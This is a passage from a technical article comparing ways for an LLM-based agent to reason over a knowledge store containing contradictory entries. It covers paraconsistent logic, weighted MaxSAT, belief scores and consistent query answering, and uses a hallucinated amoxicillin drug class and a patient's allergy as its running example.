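Each truth value is a pair that records whether the statement has support and whether it has a refutation. "Not A" swaps the two entries in A's pair. "A or B" has support if either A or B does, and a refutation only if both do.

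The earlier proof that Ana may have morphine now fails at its last step. "Amoxicillin is a macrolide" has both support and a refutation. Its support is enough to support "amoxicillin is a macrolide, or Ana may have morphine". Classical logic would use the refutation to rule out the first half of that statement and conclude the second. Here the refutation doesn't cancel the first half's support, so the whole statement can have support even if the second half has none, and it doesn't follow that Ana may have morphine.

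Containing the contradiction does not make Ana safe. The rule for `may_give` needs a class with support, which `macrolides` still has, so the reasoner still permits amoxicillin. A designer could require a class that has support and no refutation. Neither of amoxicillin's classes would qualify, so the reasoner would not permit the drug for anyone, but the agent could still reason normally about every other drug.

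### Two questions for the model

Allen and colleagues get these values by asking a language model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute that claim.

| Can verify | Can refute | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | contradictory (a "glut") |
| no | no | unknown (a "gap") |

In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, since the answer depends on whose discovery counts. The logic also has a value for failed replies, "undefined", and a compound statement is undefined if any part of it is.

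The software runs each query several times and stores the majority answer, because a statement must keep the same value throughout a proof. A wrong value also stays in the store until somebody clears it and the software runs the query again.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. Half of the answers were wrong. The baseline was a single question about whether the answer was true or false. The score is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

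| Test | Score, one question | Score, two questions | Claims decided with two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, asking the second question raised the score by 0.062, left 46 percent of claims undecided, and used about twice the time and tokens. The comparison favors the method because its score covers only the claims it decided, while the baseline had to decide all of them. Skipping hard claims would raise almost any method's score, so the tests don't show whether a second question works better than a confidence threshold that leaves as many claims undecided. The tests also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

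A glut, where a model both verifies and refutes a claim, is weak evidence that the facts are in dispute. On SimpleQA with one type of prompt, GPT models both verified and refuted 59 percent of the claims, and almost none came out as unknown. Claude models both verified and refuted 20 percent of the same claims, and 30 percent came out as unknown. Differences that large must come mainly from how the models respond when asked to verify and to refute a claim.

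### The medication store

The language model acted as a critic in the medication-safety store. Allen and colleagues wrote the 228 asserted statements (28 rules and 200 facts) and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One stated that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and derived that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o could refute this conclusion but not verify it, so the program recorded the refutation beside the derived statement, which produced a glut.

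Of the 712 derived statements, 92 became gluts in this way, including 25 about opioids and 11 about beta-blockers. GPT-4o agreed with correct conclusions, such as the claim that Valium is a sedative. It could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart. This is reasonable, since low doses protect some people and cause bleeding in others.

Conclusions unaffected by these contradictions remained available. The contradictions also help locate the error, because 25 contradictions about opioids probably all come from one bad rule.

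The experiment demonstrates containment, but because its errors were planted, it can't show how well the method would detect natural ones. It also relied on the model having correct information where the store was wrong. In the amoxicillin example, the model itself supplied the wrong drug class. If it has learned that amoxicillin is a macrolide, it will probably verify the claim and fail to refute it, so the false entry will count as true rather than contradictory.

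### What soundness and completeness guarantee

A proof method is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. Allen and colleagues show that their method keeps both properties when a language model supplies the truth values. The software saves the model's answers, which then form an ordinary assignment of truth values to the basic statements, and any such assignment could have come from some set of saved answers. Earlier theorems established soundness and completeness for all ordinary assignments, so both hold for the model's answers too.

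The argument does not assume that the answers are right, so it would work equally well for a program that tossed a coin for each statement and saved the results. If the model verifies that amoxicillin is a macrolide and cannot refute it, the permission for Ana follows soundly. Allen and colleagues accept that such an error does the same harm as a false fact in any other knowledge base.

### Giving up the cheapest entries

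A solver can instead choose between the conflicting entries, usually by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) defines this problem using hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which each have a weight. The solver looks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies every hard clause and minimizes the total weight of the soft clauses it violates.

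Suppose the one-class constraint is hard, the model's claim about macrolides has a weight of 0.6, and the formulary's claim about penicillins has a weight of 0.95. The solver can't keep both claims. Dropping the macrolide claim loses less weight, so the solver drops it, and Ana is safe. If the model had reported a confidence of 0.98, the solver would have dropped the formulary's correct claim instead. The same would have happened if the store had contained two copies of the model's claim as separate clauses, because their weights would add up to 1.2.

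*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a small language model's yes-or-no answers about 85 animals and plants. It treated each answer as a soft clause weighted by the model's confidence and added 2,612 weighted constraints from public knowledge resources, for example that dogs have tails and that no bird is a fish.

| | Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Applicable constraints satisfied |
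|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With the solver and reminders of related beliefs | 86.6 | 97.0% |

The model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree. But it also replaced a correct answer with the false one that a rat is a cat. Rats have tails and catch mice, and many weak constraints of this kind together outweighed the strong constraint that a rat is not a cat.

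The gain in accuracy is probably larger than most agents could expect. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the test facts by hand and inferred the other labels from the same constraints that the solver used, so satisfying the constraints was likely to raise the score. The model also erred mostly by accepting false statements. It accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Constraints that forbid one thing from being two incompatible things catch many of these errors.

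Later work reduced the need for people to supply the constraints. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that prompts a model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then for reasons behind those reasons. REFLEX checks whether the model accepts each statement and rule, and a solver resolves the conflicts. In one example, the model was more confident that spiders give live birth than that giraffes do, and the solver reversed the answer about spiders.

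REFLEX increased the share of constraints satisfied by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming overall accuracy, but it did not come close to BeliefBank's gain in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that much of BeliefBank's gain came from the outside knowledge in its constraints. If a model supplies both the facts and the rules, its errors can be consistent with each other.

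An agent can also keep the competing claims and update their weights. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a memory that stores candidate conclusions with belief scores and combines new evidence with old using the noisy-OR formula. Standard noisy-OR treats each piece of evidence as independent, so copies of a false claim would raise that claim's score. The scores come from a language model, and the paper does not treat them as calibrated probabilities.

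### Answers that hold in every repair

Databases had contradictory entries long before language models. *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) proposed a way to answer questions without deciding which entries are wrong. A repair is a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible, meaning that making only some of the changes would leave the database inconsistent. A consistent answer is one that holds in every repair.

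In *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki give the example of a table that lists two salaries for V. Smith, 5,000 and 8,000. One repair keeps the first and another keeps the second. Neither salary is a consistent answer, but in both repairs Smith earns one of the two amounts, and more than 4,000.

The store with two classes for amoxicillin has two repairs, one for each class. Ana's permission holds only in the repair where amoxicillin is a macrolide, so the agent withholds the drug. Carl has no recorded allergies, so his permission holds in both repairs and the agent gives him the drug. Both decisions are right, although the agent has not determined which class is true. The agent would also withhold amoxicillin from a patient with a macrolide allergy, even though the drug is safe for them, because one repair forbids it.

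Building all the repairs quickly becomes impractical. If 20 drugs each have two recorded classes, there are 2²⁰ repairs, or about a million. The 1999 method avoids building them by rewriting the question. For example, a search for consistent salaries becomes a search for salaries whose owner has no other salary on record. For amoxicillin, the same purpose is served by the earlier rule, which withholds a drug if the patient is allergic to any of its recorded classes. If the only contradictions are drugs with more than one class, the rule gives exactly the permissions that hold in every repair, and an ordinary Prolog program can compute them directly from the contradictory store.

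Not every question can be rewritten in first-order logic. When one can, a single SQL query is enough, as Wijsen explains in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*. In general, deciding whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete, even when the only constraints are keys, such as one salary per name. A single repair in which the answer fails rules it out, but finding that repair may take exponential time. *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering* (2019) describes a program that leaves this search to a SAT solver.

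An agent that composes its own questions may have more trouble than a fixed application. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) shows that even for questions that are each easy to rewrite, the problem becomes much harder when the question can vary as well as the data. Evaluating a rewritten question naïvely can take time exponential in the question's length. Hannula also found a class of questions for which the time stays polynomial, but only when each key is a single field.

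A new entry can remove a consistent answer. Before the model added `macrolides`, "amoxicillin is a penicillin" held in the only repair. Afterwards it does not hold in every repair, so one hallucination has made a true answer unavailable. If the model hallucinates often, the agent could lose many true answers this way.

Wijsen describes prioritized repairs, which can limit this loss by ranking entries, much as in belief revision. If the formulary ranks above the model's memory, only the repair with `penicillins` remains, and the patient with a macrolide allergy can have amoxicillin again.

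Requiring all repairs to agree works better for permissions than for warnings. *Why not?* (2025), a paper on repairs in ontologies, also defines "brave" answers, which need to hold in at least one repair. An agent could warn a nurse about a possible allergic reaction if any repair implies one. If all repairs had to agree, Ana would not get the drug, but the nurse would not be warned about it either.

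### How the approaches compare

The table shows what each approach would decide about an amoxicillin prescription while both classes are on record. It assumes the allergy lists are complete.

| | Ana (allergic to penicillins) | Carl (no allergies) | Patient allergic to macrolides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | withhold | permit | permit |
| Paraconsistent, any supported class | permit | permit | permit |
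| Paraconsistent, only unrefuted classes | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| Weighted, formulary counts more | withhold | permit | permit |
| Weighted, model counts more | permit | permit | withhold |
| Consistent query answering | withhold | permit | withhold |

Weighted solving is the only approach here that can get all three decisions right, but with bad weights it endangers Ana. It also always favors one of the conflicting facts, so the agent may have no sign that the choice was close. Consistent query answering protects Ana without weights, and its one mistake is to withhold a safe drug. It is therefore the better default for permissions when the designer doesn't trust the confidence scores.

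The methods also differ in running time. In the medication test, the rules took 0.006 seconds to produce the 712 new statements, while the 4,272 model calls needed to evaluate them took 463 seconds. Without a model as critic, paraconsistent reasoning over a store of that size would be fast. Weighted solving and consistent query answering need no model calls once the entries are in the store, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of conflicts.

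None of these approaches helps if `macrolides` is the only class on record. The false entry then has support and no refutation, so a paraconsistent reasoner uses it like any other. It violates no constraint, so the solver keeps it. The store is already consistent, so its only repair is the store itself, and Ana's permission counts as a consistent answer.

The agent needs something that conflicts with the false entry. In the medication store, the planted rules contradicted nothing until GPT-4o evaluated their conclusions. An agent could similarly ask a language model to refute the class it has stored for amoxicillin. A different model from the one that supplied the class would be preferable, because Tan and colleagues found that a second model seldom repeated errors that the first made consistently.
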